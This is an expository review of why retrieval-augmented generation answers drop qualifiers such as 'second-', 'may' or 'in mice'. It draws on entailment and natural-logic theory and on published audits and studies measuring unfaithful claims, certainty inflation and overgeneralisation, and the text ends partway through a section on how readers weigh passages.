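# Lost qualifiers and other unfaithful claims in retrieval-augmented generation

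## What makes an answer faithful to its sources?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers a question from passages that a search step has retrieved. The term dates from 2020, and the method has become a common way to give a model recent, private or specialised material that its training did not cover. It also lets users check the answer against its sources. The answer can still misstate those sources. Some of these errors are inventions, and others are omissions that are easy to miss. For example, a passage describes a college as the second-oldest in its state, and the answer calls it the oldest. The missing "second-" is a qualifier, a word or phrase that limits a claim. Other qualifiers include "may", "in mice" and "one of".

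The evidential weight of a passage or sentence is how much it influences what the model writes. One proposed explanation for lost qualifiers is concentration, where one passage or sentence has most of that weight. The model might then repeat the favoured sentence and neglect the words elsewhere that limit it. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have measured concentration and lost qualifiers together. Testing it requires a clear account of when an answer has misstated its sources, because every short answer leaves out most of the words in them.

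### From search to answer

Before any question arrives, a RAG system splits documents into passages, often a few sentences or paragraphs long, and stores them in an index. When a question comes in, the system compares it with the indexed passages, either by shared words or by lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieves the few that match best. It then gives those passages and the question to the model that writes the answer, called the reader. The reader may not receive a sentence that was split off into another passage.

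Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, work similarly. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe a custom version of Gemini that runs alongside Google's search ranking and its database of facts. They class the product as closer to RAG than to a chatbot that answers from parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training.

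The reader writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passages and whatever it has written so far. A decoding rule then picks one, either the likeliest token or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. For a question q, passages D and an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these steps:

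P(y₁ … y_T | q, D) = P(y₁ | q, D) × P(y₂ | y₁, q, D) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, q, D)

As an invented example, suppose one passage contains the sentence "Hartwell is the second-oldest college in the state". After writing "Hartwell is the", the reader gives "second" a probability of 0.7 and "oldest" 0.25. A reader that always picks the most likely token keeps the qualifier, while one that samples according to these probabilities loses it in about a quarter of its answers. The qualifier can be lost at this token because it comes before the word it limits. In "reduces swelling in mice", the qualifier comes afterward, so it is lost if the reader ends the sentence at "swelling".

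The passages affect every one of these probabilities, but so does training, and the formula doesn't require the next token to agree with the passages. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a related point about the summarisation systems of their day in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Developers trained most of those systems to give high probability, word by word, to summaries that people had written. That objective does not necessarily reward agreement with the source document, so a summary can conflict with it and still have a fairly high probability. A qualifier could be lost this way, because "second" is only one of perhaps twenty tokens in the sentence, and a word-by-word score has no special penalty for an error that reverses the meaning.

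### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support it. An answer can be faithful without being true, and vice versa.

Maynez and colleagues give an example of a true statement that was not faithful to its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it never mentioned the year of the election. One model's single-sentence summary correctly put the election in 2016, as did the summary a journalist had written for the article. The model's summary also wrongly named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin"; there was no Conservative MP of that name.

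In the opposite case, an answer faithfully follows a bad source. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post about early errors in the product, describes a question that hardly any serious web pages had addressed. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its own site, and an AI Overview "faithfully linked" to it, in Google's words. Google attributes the error to the shortage of good sources. Checking an answer against its passages cannot catch this kind of error, because the passages themselves are wrong.

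Users want true answers, and the retrieved passages can be a better guide to the truth than the model's memory. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for checking RAG answers, gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the company's current documents should settle the question, whatever the model may remember. Holding an answer strictly to the passages also makes checking possible, since anyone can verify a claim by reading them and nothing else.

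Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 RAG answers in which annotators marked the faulty words. If an answer named a local officer whom the passages did not name, the annotators marked the name as an error even if it might have been correct. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. They also gave the possibly true cases a separate tag so that other researchers could apply a looser standard.

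Maynez and colleagues preferred the looser standard for summaries. They pointed out that a good sports report draws on its writer's understanding of the game. They accepted additions from background knowledge as long as the result was factual, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus.

The choice of test matters for lost qualifiers. Suppose a passage reports that a drug reduced swelling in mice, and later trials found the same effect in patients. An answer that omits "in mice" is true, so it passes the looser test, but it fails the strict one because the passages support the claim only for mice. The strict test is better for studying how a reader uses its passages, because it compares the answer only with those passages, so a lucky guess does not pass.

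### Three verdicts on a claim

Checking an answer starts with its individual claims. A claim is a statement that a person could check by itself, and most sentences contain several. The test is whether the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write D ⊨ s when a source document D entails a sentence s from the answer. With a single claim as s, there are three possible verdicts. The claim is entailed if D ⊨ s, contradicted if D ⊨ ¬s (the document entails that the claim is false), and unsupported if neither holds, because the document leaves the matter open.

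Xu and colleagues found all three in AI Overviews. One overview included the claim that Ryan Coogler had won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, which a cited page directly supported. Another described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, which contradicted a cited page's explanation that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. A third listed Coachella tickets as available on AXS, which may well be true but is unsupported, because none of the cited pages mentioned that ticketing site.

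Yu and colleagues count a whole answer as unfaithful if even one of its claims is contradicted or unsupported. Before the claims are checked, a language model splits the answer into separate claims. It must preserve negations, quantities, time expressions and words such as "may", because dropping them can change a claim's meaning, which is the same kind of error the check is meant to detect.

Some claims follow from a source only when it is combined with outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues discuss an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary stated that Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but the article alone does not entail it. Ding and colleagues put such claims in a separate class, in which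 the source D does not entail the claim s, but D and outside knowledge E together do. They have to assume that D and E do not contradict each other, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Under the strict rule of Yu and colleagues, the Masters claim is unsupported.

Ding and colleagues treat word meanings and grammar rules as part of every document. A person needs only English to see that "second-oldest" excludes "oldest", so they don't have to judge anything about outside knowledge.

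Published collections and audits use different names for the verdicts, and the names do not match exactly.

| Verdict | Yu and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | Entailed | No mark | Explicitly or implicitly supported | Clear; some of "vague" |
| Contradicted | Contradicted | Evident or subtle conflict | Contradicting | Incorrect |
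| Unsupported | Baseless | Evident or subtle baseless information | Fabricated; also claims that need outside knowledge | Omitted; some of "vague" |

Xu and colleagues have a fifth label, "ambiguous", for claims on which the cited pages conflict, such as whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024. Their "vague" label deserves some caution because it covers claims with only broad or inferred support, yet the audit counts them as consistent with their sources. One example is an overview's statement that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. The cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave a typical length. The 2025 finishing time does not entail the 2026 one, so by the test of entailment the overview had dropped a qualifier, the year.

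Other cases depend on which part of the sentence a qualifier modifies. Ding and colleagues quote a summary in which a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if "in 2007" dates the protests, but not if it dates the relocation. Ding and colleagues keep both verdicts and label the sentence ambiguous.

### When a word can safely go

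Linguists and logicians have long studied which omissions preserve truth. One branch of this work, natural logic, dates back to Aristotle's syllogisms and describes valid inferences in terms of ordinary sentences, without first translating them into formal notation. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning break the step from one sentence to another into small edits, each a deletion, insertion or substitution. Each edit creates a relation between the old expression and the new one, and the surrounding sentence determines how that relation carries over to the whole.

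Deleting a qualifier usually broadens a claim's meaning. If "Hartwell is a red-brick college" in the source becomes "Hartwell is a college" in the answer, the answer is less informative but still faithful, because every red-brick college is a college.

The rule depends on the kind of word that goes. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, sets out the standard classes of adjective, which differ in how the set that an adjective and noun pick out relates to the set for the noun alone:

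- Intersective adjectives, such as "carnivorous", pick out the overlap of two sets. A carnivorous mammal is carnivorous and is a mammal.
- Subsective adjectives, such as "skilful", only guarantee the noun. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist.
- Privative adjectives, such as "counterfeit" and "former", exclude the noun. A former senator is not a senator.
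- Plain nonsubsective adjectives, such as "alleged" and "potential", settle nothing. An alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer.

Deleting an adjective from either of the first two classes leaves a claim that the source entails. Deleting a privative adjective produces a claim that contradicts the source, and deleting "alleged" produces one that the source does not support.

"Second-" in "second-oldest" does not fit neatly into any of these classes, because it modifies "oldest" rather than "college". If Hartwell is the second-oldest college in the state, exactly one college there is older, so Hartwell is not the oldest. MacCartney and Manning use the term "alternation" for the relation between two sets that share no members and do not together cover everything, and they assign the same relation to "former student" and "student". Dropping "second-" therefore has the same effect as replacing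 "cat" with "dog", even though it looks like a harmless shortening, and the verdict is "contradicted".

This reasoning assumes that no two colleges tie and that both rankings cover the same group. If the passage ranks Hartwell second in the country and the answer ranks it first in the state, both can be true, so the answer is merely unsupported.

"One of the oldest", by contrast, leaves open whether Hartwell is the oldest, because the oldest college is also one of the oldest. An answer that calls Hartwell the oldest is therefore unsupported. The phrase doesn't entail that Hartwell is not the oldest either, since someone can write "one of the oldest, and perhaps the oldest" without contradiction. Many people would still infer that it is not, which is a reasonable guess because a writer who could have made the stronger claim would probably have made it.

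If a source calls Hartwell "the oldest college in the state", the shortened claim that it is "the oldest college" is unsupported, because it means Hartwell is older than every college anywhere. *Natural logic and textual inference* (MacCartney, 2014) lists superlatives among the expressions that block the usual inference from deletion. For example, having climbed the tallest building in Asia does not show that someone has climbed the tallest building. But if the user asked which college is the oldest in the state, the answer "Hartwell is the oldest" loses nothing, because the missing words are in the question. A checker therefore has to read the claim together with the question, which is why Yu and colleagues give their checking model the question.

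Certainty inflation is restating a hedged claim as more certain than the source makes it, for example by deleting "may" from "the drug may reduce swelling". MacCartney orders "definitely", "probably" and "maybe" by strength, and a stronger claim entails a weaker one but not the reverse. The source is compatible with "the drug reduces swelling" but does not entail it, so the verdict is unsupported.

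A source that says "the drug reduces swelling in mice" does not support the claim "the drug reduces swelling". In the present tense, the shortened sentence reads as a general statement about what the drug does, usually in people, and a result in mice leaves that open. This is the trickiest of these examples because the deletion looks safe by the default rule. MacCartney's slides count the removal of modifiers as broadening, and a cat that ate a fat rat did eat a rat. Likewise, a drug that reduced swelling in some mice did reduce swelling in something, but almost nobody would understand the shortened sentence that way. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about what the shortened sentence conveys.

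Deleting an adjective from a negated claim can make it unfaithful to its source. "No red car was sold" does not entail "no car was sold", because a dealer who sold no red cars may have sold blue ones. If no car was sold, however, then no red car was sold. A medical answer could make the same error by shortening "no serious side effects" to "no side effects". If the source said "the patient had serious side effects", deleting "serious" would be safe because the source would still support the shorter claim.

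*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) sorts such words by the direction of inference they allow. After "some" or "several", broadening a noun preserves truth. After "no", "few" or "at most", narrowing the noun preserves truth but broadening it does not. "Every" allows the noun that follows it to be narrowed and the rest of the sentence to be broadened. "Every young person laughed loudly" therefore entails that every young person laughed, but not that every person laughed loudly. After "most" and "the", neither broadening nor narrowing the noun is safe. Two reversals can cancel each other. In an example from MacCartney and Manning, "nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "nobody can enter without a passport", because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction.

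These classes aren't enough to decide every case mechanically. In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch took 60 adjectives of the "fake" and "alleged" kinds and found ten newspaper sentences for each. They deleted the adjective and asked five people whether the original sentence entailed the shorter one. The control was 100 randomly chosen adjective and noun pairs, most of them presumably of the "red car" kind. People judged that the entailment held in 96% of cases for the control pairs, as theory predicts. For adjectives like "alleged", theory predicts that people will answer "unknown", but they judged that the entailment held in 80% of cases.

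The rest of the sentence can make an adjective such as "alleged" or "expected" safe to drop. Officials who have opened an investigation into a man's alleged role have opened an investigation into his role, and a plan for dealing with an expected surge in unemployment is a plan for dealing with a surge. The noun also matters. People accepted that someone who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but a prisoner who went through a mock execution was not executed. Partee had already questioned the class of privative adjectives, such as "fake", which are supposed to rule out the noun they modify. "Is that gun real or fake?" is a sensible question, which suggests that people stretch "gun" to cover fake ones when the context calls for it.

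These results count against any method that scans for a list of dangerous words and reports an error whenever an answer drops one. A sound test compares the whole claim with the whole source. The judgment on "second-oldest" still holds, because it follows from what the ranks mean.

### Where the qualifier stands

How much of the source a reader has to check depends on where the qualifier is. It may be in the same sentence as the words the answer repeats. Niu and colleagues recorded such a case in an answer to a question about preparing for an ultrasound scan. A single sentence in the source recommended 3D scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures, and between 24 and 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an evident conflict.

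The qualifier may also be in another sentence or another passage. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) studied the more general problem that a sentence taken out of a document can depend on information that is not in the sentence. It defined a task in which a person or model rewrites such a sentence so that it makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning. Retrieval creates the same problem whenever it splits a document into passages.

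Yu and colleagues give a constructed example in which four sentences set out the rules for a free trial. The first restricts an extension to the free-trial plan, the second restricts it to new users and requires them to verify their identity, and the fourth allows eligible users to request one extension of seven days. The claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial is entailed only by these three sentences together. The checking model finds no support for it in any pair of neighbouring sentences and reaches the right verdict only from the full text. An answer that offered the extension to any user who asks would seem nearly correct if compared with the fourth sentence alone, but the second sentence contradicts it.

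The college example has a version of this kind too. One passage in a guidebook explains that its rankings cover only public colleges, and another contains the sentence "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state". An answer that copies this sentence word for word still loses the qualifier "public". The second passage entails the claim on its own, but not when read with the first. If the search step never fetched the first passage, the answer is faithful to everything the reader had, and the qualifier was lost during the search or when the document was split into passages.

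Concentration bears on these two situations very differently. When the limit is in a separate sentence, concentration directly explains the error, because a reader that gives nearly all the weight to one sentence will tend to miss the limit. If so, moving some weight to the limiting sentence should bring the qualifier back more often. Even then, other explanations remain possible, since a reader could give weight to both sentences and fail to combine them.

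When the qualifier is in the favoured sentence, concentrating on that sentence should help preserve it. A reader that relied entirely on "Hartwell is the second-oldest college in the state" would still have the word "second" in front of it. Weight could explain the loss only if the reader weighed words unevenly within the sentence, with much on "oldest" and little on "second-". That is a different hypothesis from the one about passages and sentences, and it needs its own measurements. The cause could also be something other than weight, such as training that makes "the oldest" a likelier phrase than "the second-oldest". An experiment that counts lost qualifiers without recording where each one appeared would mix cases that concentration can explain directly with cases that it cannot.

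## How often do answers lose qualifiers that their sources contain?

Some researchers check answers that a model wrote from retrieved passages, but they count lost qualifiers together with every other kind of unfaithful claim. Others count lost qualifiers separately, but they give the model a text to rewrite or summarise, without any retrieval.

### Google's AI Overviews

The largest count of the first kind comes from Google's AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google from one location in the United States and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. It reached a verdict on 98,020 claims:

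| Verdict | Counted as | Share | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Consistent | 84.6% | 82,933 |
| Vague | Consistent | 4.4% | 4,271 |
| Ambiguous | Inconsistent | 1.4% | 1,367 |
| Incorrect | Inconsistent | 2.7% | 2,609 |
| Omitted | Inconsistent | 7.0% | 6,840 |

The last three rows make up the headline figure of 11.0% inconsistent claims. About 42% of the overviews had no inconsistent claims at all.

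The true rate is probably lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. If those sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages also changed before the researchers captured them. This was worst for weather queries, where an overview could give the right temperature and still fail the check a few hours later.

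A cited page contradicts 2.7% of the claims. One of these, that Artemis II orbits the Moon, omits a limit stated in its source. But the same category would also include wrong dates and swapped scores, and Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,609 contradictions are of each kind.

Better sources do not seem to be enough to fix this. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for ordinary first-page results. But Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim fidelity were largely independent, as one would expect if many errors arise when the model writes the overview rather than when the system picks its pages.

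The "vague" category probably includes other lost qualifiers besides the year in the Oscars claim. In one example from the checking model's instructions, a page mentions "several hardware upgrades" in Apple's latest phone, and the claim is that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, which the page does not entail. Counting all vague claims as inconsistent would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%, but this overcorrects because some vague claims do follow from their sources.

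Other lost qualifiers may sit in the "clear" category. The checking model's instructions include a warning about numbers and dates attached to the wrong thing, but no similar warning about a missing "may" or "one of". Two annotators rechecked 20 claims from each category and disagreed with the model on two of the 100. The model had been too lenient both times, and one of those verdicts was "clear". One mistake in 20 claims is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, but even a 1% rate would affect more than 800 of the almost 83,000 clear claims.

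These data also can't show how often overviews preserved a hedge such as "may", because the model that extracted the claims was told to skip speculative statements. Its instructions gave "The company may benefit in the future" as an example. Hedged claims therefore tend to be left out of the count, while claims that have lost their hedges look like plain facts and are included.

### The errors that annotators overlooked

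Yu and colleagues sorted errors by type, which comes closer to measuring lost qualifiers. They rechecked 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, the collection annotated by Niu and colleagues. A language model flagged 1,546 answers where its results differed from the original annotations, and two of the researchers then reviewed each one. They marked 3,540 additional error spans, or stretches of faulty text.

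| Type of error | Added spans | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source described Turkey as the easiest place to enter Syria; the answer called it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numeric or logical error | 900 | 25.4% | An illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew; the answer had 100 passengers and 5 crew |
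| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | The source noted that a fraternity suing a magazine would have to establish damages; the answer stated that it could not show financial harm |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | "Joe Doe" in the source became "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

Lost qualifiers most likely fall under unsupported generalisation and inference stated as fact, which together make up 56% of the added spans. The fraternity example fits well, because the answer turned a condition into a finding. The Turkey example fits less well, because replacing "easiest" with "common" changes the claim itself instead of only removing its limit. So 56% is not an estimate of the share of lost qualifiers, even within this collection.

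The percentages also cover only the errors that the first annotators missed, which are probably subtler than average. They do not measure how often an answer contains such an error. The collection includes question answering, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. It dates from 2024, so the models that wrote the answers are now old.

The recheck shows how easily people overlook small errors of this kind. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the answers. Another group's earlier recheck of 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Published error rates that depend on a single round of human annotation may therefore be too low.

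### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured lost hedges directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, without retrieval and mostly using single sentences. Of these, 397 reported scientific findings and 800 came from radiology reports. Half of those 800 contained a hedging phrase such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients.

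In one case, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The small open model Qwen3 8B dropped the qualifier and attributed the space to the disease.

If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the shift between a source and its rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. A positive δ is certainty inflation. They estimated the sign of δ by asking another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of the two texts expressed more certainty, without telling it which was the original. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time.

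People find this judgement difficult. When 129 annotators compared 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's verdicts correlated better with the average human verdict (0.47) than a typical annotator's did (0.34). That makes the method reasonable for comparing models and tasks, but less reliable for judging any single pair.

The distortion rates varied widely by task:

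| Task | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewriting a finding as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplifying a radiology sentence | 12.5% | 26.8% |

These rates count both strengthened and weakened claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often, but Llama weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them.

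Journalists also drop hedges, so news style explains part of the higher rate for news. But by the same measure, human-written news about the scientific findings distorted them in only 23.9% of cases. Belem and colleagues caution that the comparison was not controlled, because the journalists may have had other information and aims.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). Models in these results often made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them (31.0% versus 15.1%).

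Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened about 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Any RAG system that condenses its passages before giving them to the reader adds a step that can lose hedges.

Random sampling of tokens does not explain the losses. When Belem and colleagues made the models choose the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through added certainty. In the invented Hartwell example, greedy decoding kept "second-" because it was the more likely word, but it drops the hedge every time the unhedged wording is more likely.

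Instructions reduced distortion somewhat. For the scientific tasks, Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid adding unsupported content, and preserve the certainty of the original, in turn. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards stronger claims. The models still changed the certainty of about two in five sentences, but they strengthened and weakened claims about equally often.

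The concentration hypothesis, that models put too much weight on one passage or sentence, cannot explain the losses in these single-sentence tests. The models often lost the hedge even though it was in the same sentence as the claim and there was no competing passage.

Belem and colleagues also tested the models on whole documents, which are closer to what a RAG reader receives. Across 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that could be matched between source and output, and they strengthened claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they weakened them. In full radiology findings, the rate of certainty changes was only 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as initial evidence because they validated the sentence comparisons against human judgements but not the matching step.

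### Findings that outgrow their studies

A summary can keep every "may" and still omit whom a finding applies to, at what dose and over what period. One medical abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period.

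The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They too used no retrieval. The sources were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes in the conclusions:

- a statement about a quantified or specific group becomes a generic one, such as "parental warmth is protective"
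- a result in the past tense moves to the present tense
- a description of a result becomes a recommendation

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained at least one such broad conclusion and its source did not. When the six newer models were simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, the rates were 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26% for ChatGPT-4.5, 29% for DeepSeek, 48% for ChatGPT-4o and 71% for Llama 3.3 70B.

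Across the models, a prompt that told them not to introduce inaccuracies was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's overgeneralisation rate rose from 29% to 67% with this prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its rate fell from 14% to 8%.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Summaries by press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have contained more broad conclusions than the specialists' did.

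This measure counts some changes that many readers would accept, such as the change from "caffeinated coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats of a certain kind to "does not significantly increase" them. The first claim doesn't entail the second, since one trial's result does not guarantee a general truth, but scientists routinely generalize this way, often with good reason. Peters and Chin-Yee judged claims against the original text, much as the strict test of faithfulness does, and did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

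Their result on randomness conflicts with the one from Belem and colleagues. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where a model chooses the most likely token almost every time, than at temperature 0.7. The two studies differ in models, tasks and definitions, and a setting that helps a model keep the past tense does not necessarily help it keep "may". It is too early to recommend either setting for protecting qualifiers in general.

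The ten models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Belem and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they still altered the certainty of many claims. But that study tested hedges, not scope, so we can't tell from it whether the findings on scope hold for later models.

### Lower error rates in some RAG tests

Tests of actual RAG systems have found overall error rates lower than 50% or 70%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems, and the best combined GPT-5 with keyword search. For that system, 1.5% of claims were unsupported or contradicted on 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and 1.2% on 168 questions in French about a national civil code.

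Counting whole answers gives a less comfortable picture. The same system made at least one such error in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. Long answers account for most of the difference. If each of n claims independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The GDPR answers averaged about 18 claims each. At an error rate of 1.5% per claim, roughly 24% of answers would contain at least one error, which is close to what Das and colleagues observed. In the worst systems, which used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half the answers had an error.

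These low claim rates warrant some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. By their definitions, it should never exceed the main rate, but for the GPT-5 system on the civil code, the stricter rate is 6.1% and the main rate is 1.2%. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, the same system made an error in 22.5% of GDPR answers and 33.8% of civil code answers. The study does not separate cases where the retrieved text contained the answer from cases where it did not.

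Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, did make that separation. They tested RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each, with one document per question. The document contained the answer for 982 of the questions. On these, the Google and CustomGPT.ai products gave 70 and 64 wrong answers across the three rounds, or about 2% each. Across all 1,000 questions, excluding any that a product declined to answer, accuracy was between 97.0% and 98.0% for all three products, compared with 34.0% for a model without retrieval.

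The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this, released their logs, and had a panel of three models from different companies grade the answers without being told which product generated them. Their product did not come first on their main score, and the 2% figure is about the same for its competitor, so the conflict of interest probably matters little here.

The type of question is a more serious limit. When the right answer is a name or a date, there is hardly any room to lose a qualifier, and the graders checked only whether the answer matched the known one. Almost all the wrong answers came with retrieved sources, so finding a document was not enough to ensure a correct answer. For the 18 questions whose documents lacked the answer, Google's product answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9.

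The think tank RAND tested something closer to qualifiers. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an essay generated by ChatGPT, RAND's researchers assembled 240 claims about 14 RAND policy reports and asked three document-based systems to sort them into six categories, including "partially true". The systems matched the experts' labels for 48% to 54% of the claims, and for 75% to 80% when the only options were true and false. One system marked as true a claim that several signs of teacher stress all showed a statistically significant increase. The report did not describe one of those signs, difficulty coping, as significant.

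The RAND figures come second-hand from an AI-generated summary, which could itself have lost qualifiers. The test also asked systems to judge claims that someone else wrote. A system that fails to notice a missing qualifier may well omit it from its own answers too, but the RAND figures do not measure that.

### The missing count

The studies sort lost qualifiers into different categories, always together with other errors or changes.

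| Study | Did the model answer from retrieved passages? | What the study counted | Where a lost qualifier would appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Claims | Any category, including "clear" if the checker missed it |
| Yu and colleagues | For some answers | Added error spans | Mainly generalisation or inference stated as fact |
| Belem and colleagues | No | Rewritten sentences and matched claims | Increased certainty, for hedges only |
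| Peters and Chin-Yee | No | Summaries | Overgeneralisation, together with changes of tense |
| Das and colleagues | Yes | Claims and answers | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | Yes | Short answers | Wrong answers, if the qualifier affects the answer at all |

None of them starts from the qualified statements in the sources. A direct count would list the qualified statements in the passages the reader received, find the ones the answer uses, and record how many kept their qualifiers. Without the number of qualified statements used, a rate of 2.7% or 11.0% of claims could mean that models rarely lose qualifiers, or that they often lose them but most claims had no qualifier in the source.

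The studies of retrieved answers also do not distinguish qualifiers in the sentence that the answer repeats from those in another sentence or passage, so they cannot show whether lost qualifiers are concentrated in either group. The AI Overviews audit does not distinguish limits that the model received but left out from limits that it never received, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and the model may have received only extracts.

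## How does a reader weigh several passages as it writes?

The errors counted so far appeared in finished answers, which don't show how the reader combined its passages. How it combines them depends on its design. The earliest RAG models gave each passage a numerical weight and used the weights to combine the predictions made from each passage. Fusion-in-Decoder, from the same year, encodes each passage separately and combines them inside the network as it writes. Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt. Researchers can look up the weights in the first design, but in the other two they have to estimate each passage's influence by experiment.

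### A numerical weight for each passage

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. It represented the question x and each passage z as lists of numbers, q(x) and d(z), and based the passage's weight on how well the two lists matched:

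p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The system kept the few passages with the highest weights. Training adjusted q(x) so that passages scored higher if they helped with the answer, but each weight was fixed before the reader wrote anything.

The reader, a model called BART with 400 million parameters, never saw two passages together. It took the question with one passage at a time and computed separate token probabilities for each. Lewis and colleagues combined these in two ways. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer y under each passage, and only then sums over the passages:

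P(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_{i−1})

RAG-Token sums over the passages at every token, inside the product:

P(y | x) ≈ Π_i [ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_{i−1}) ]

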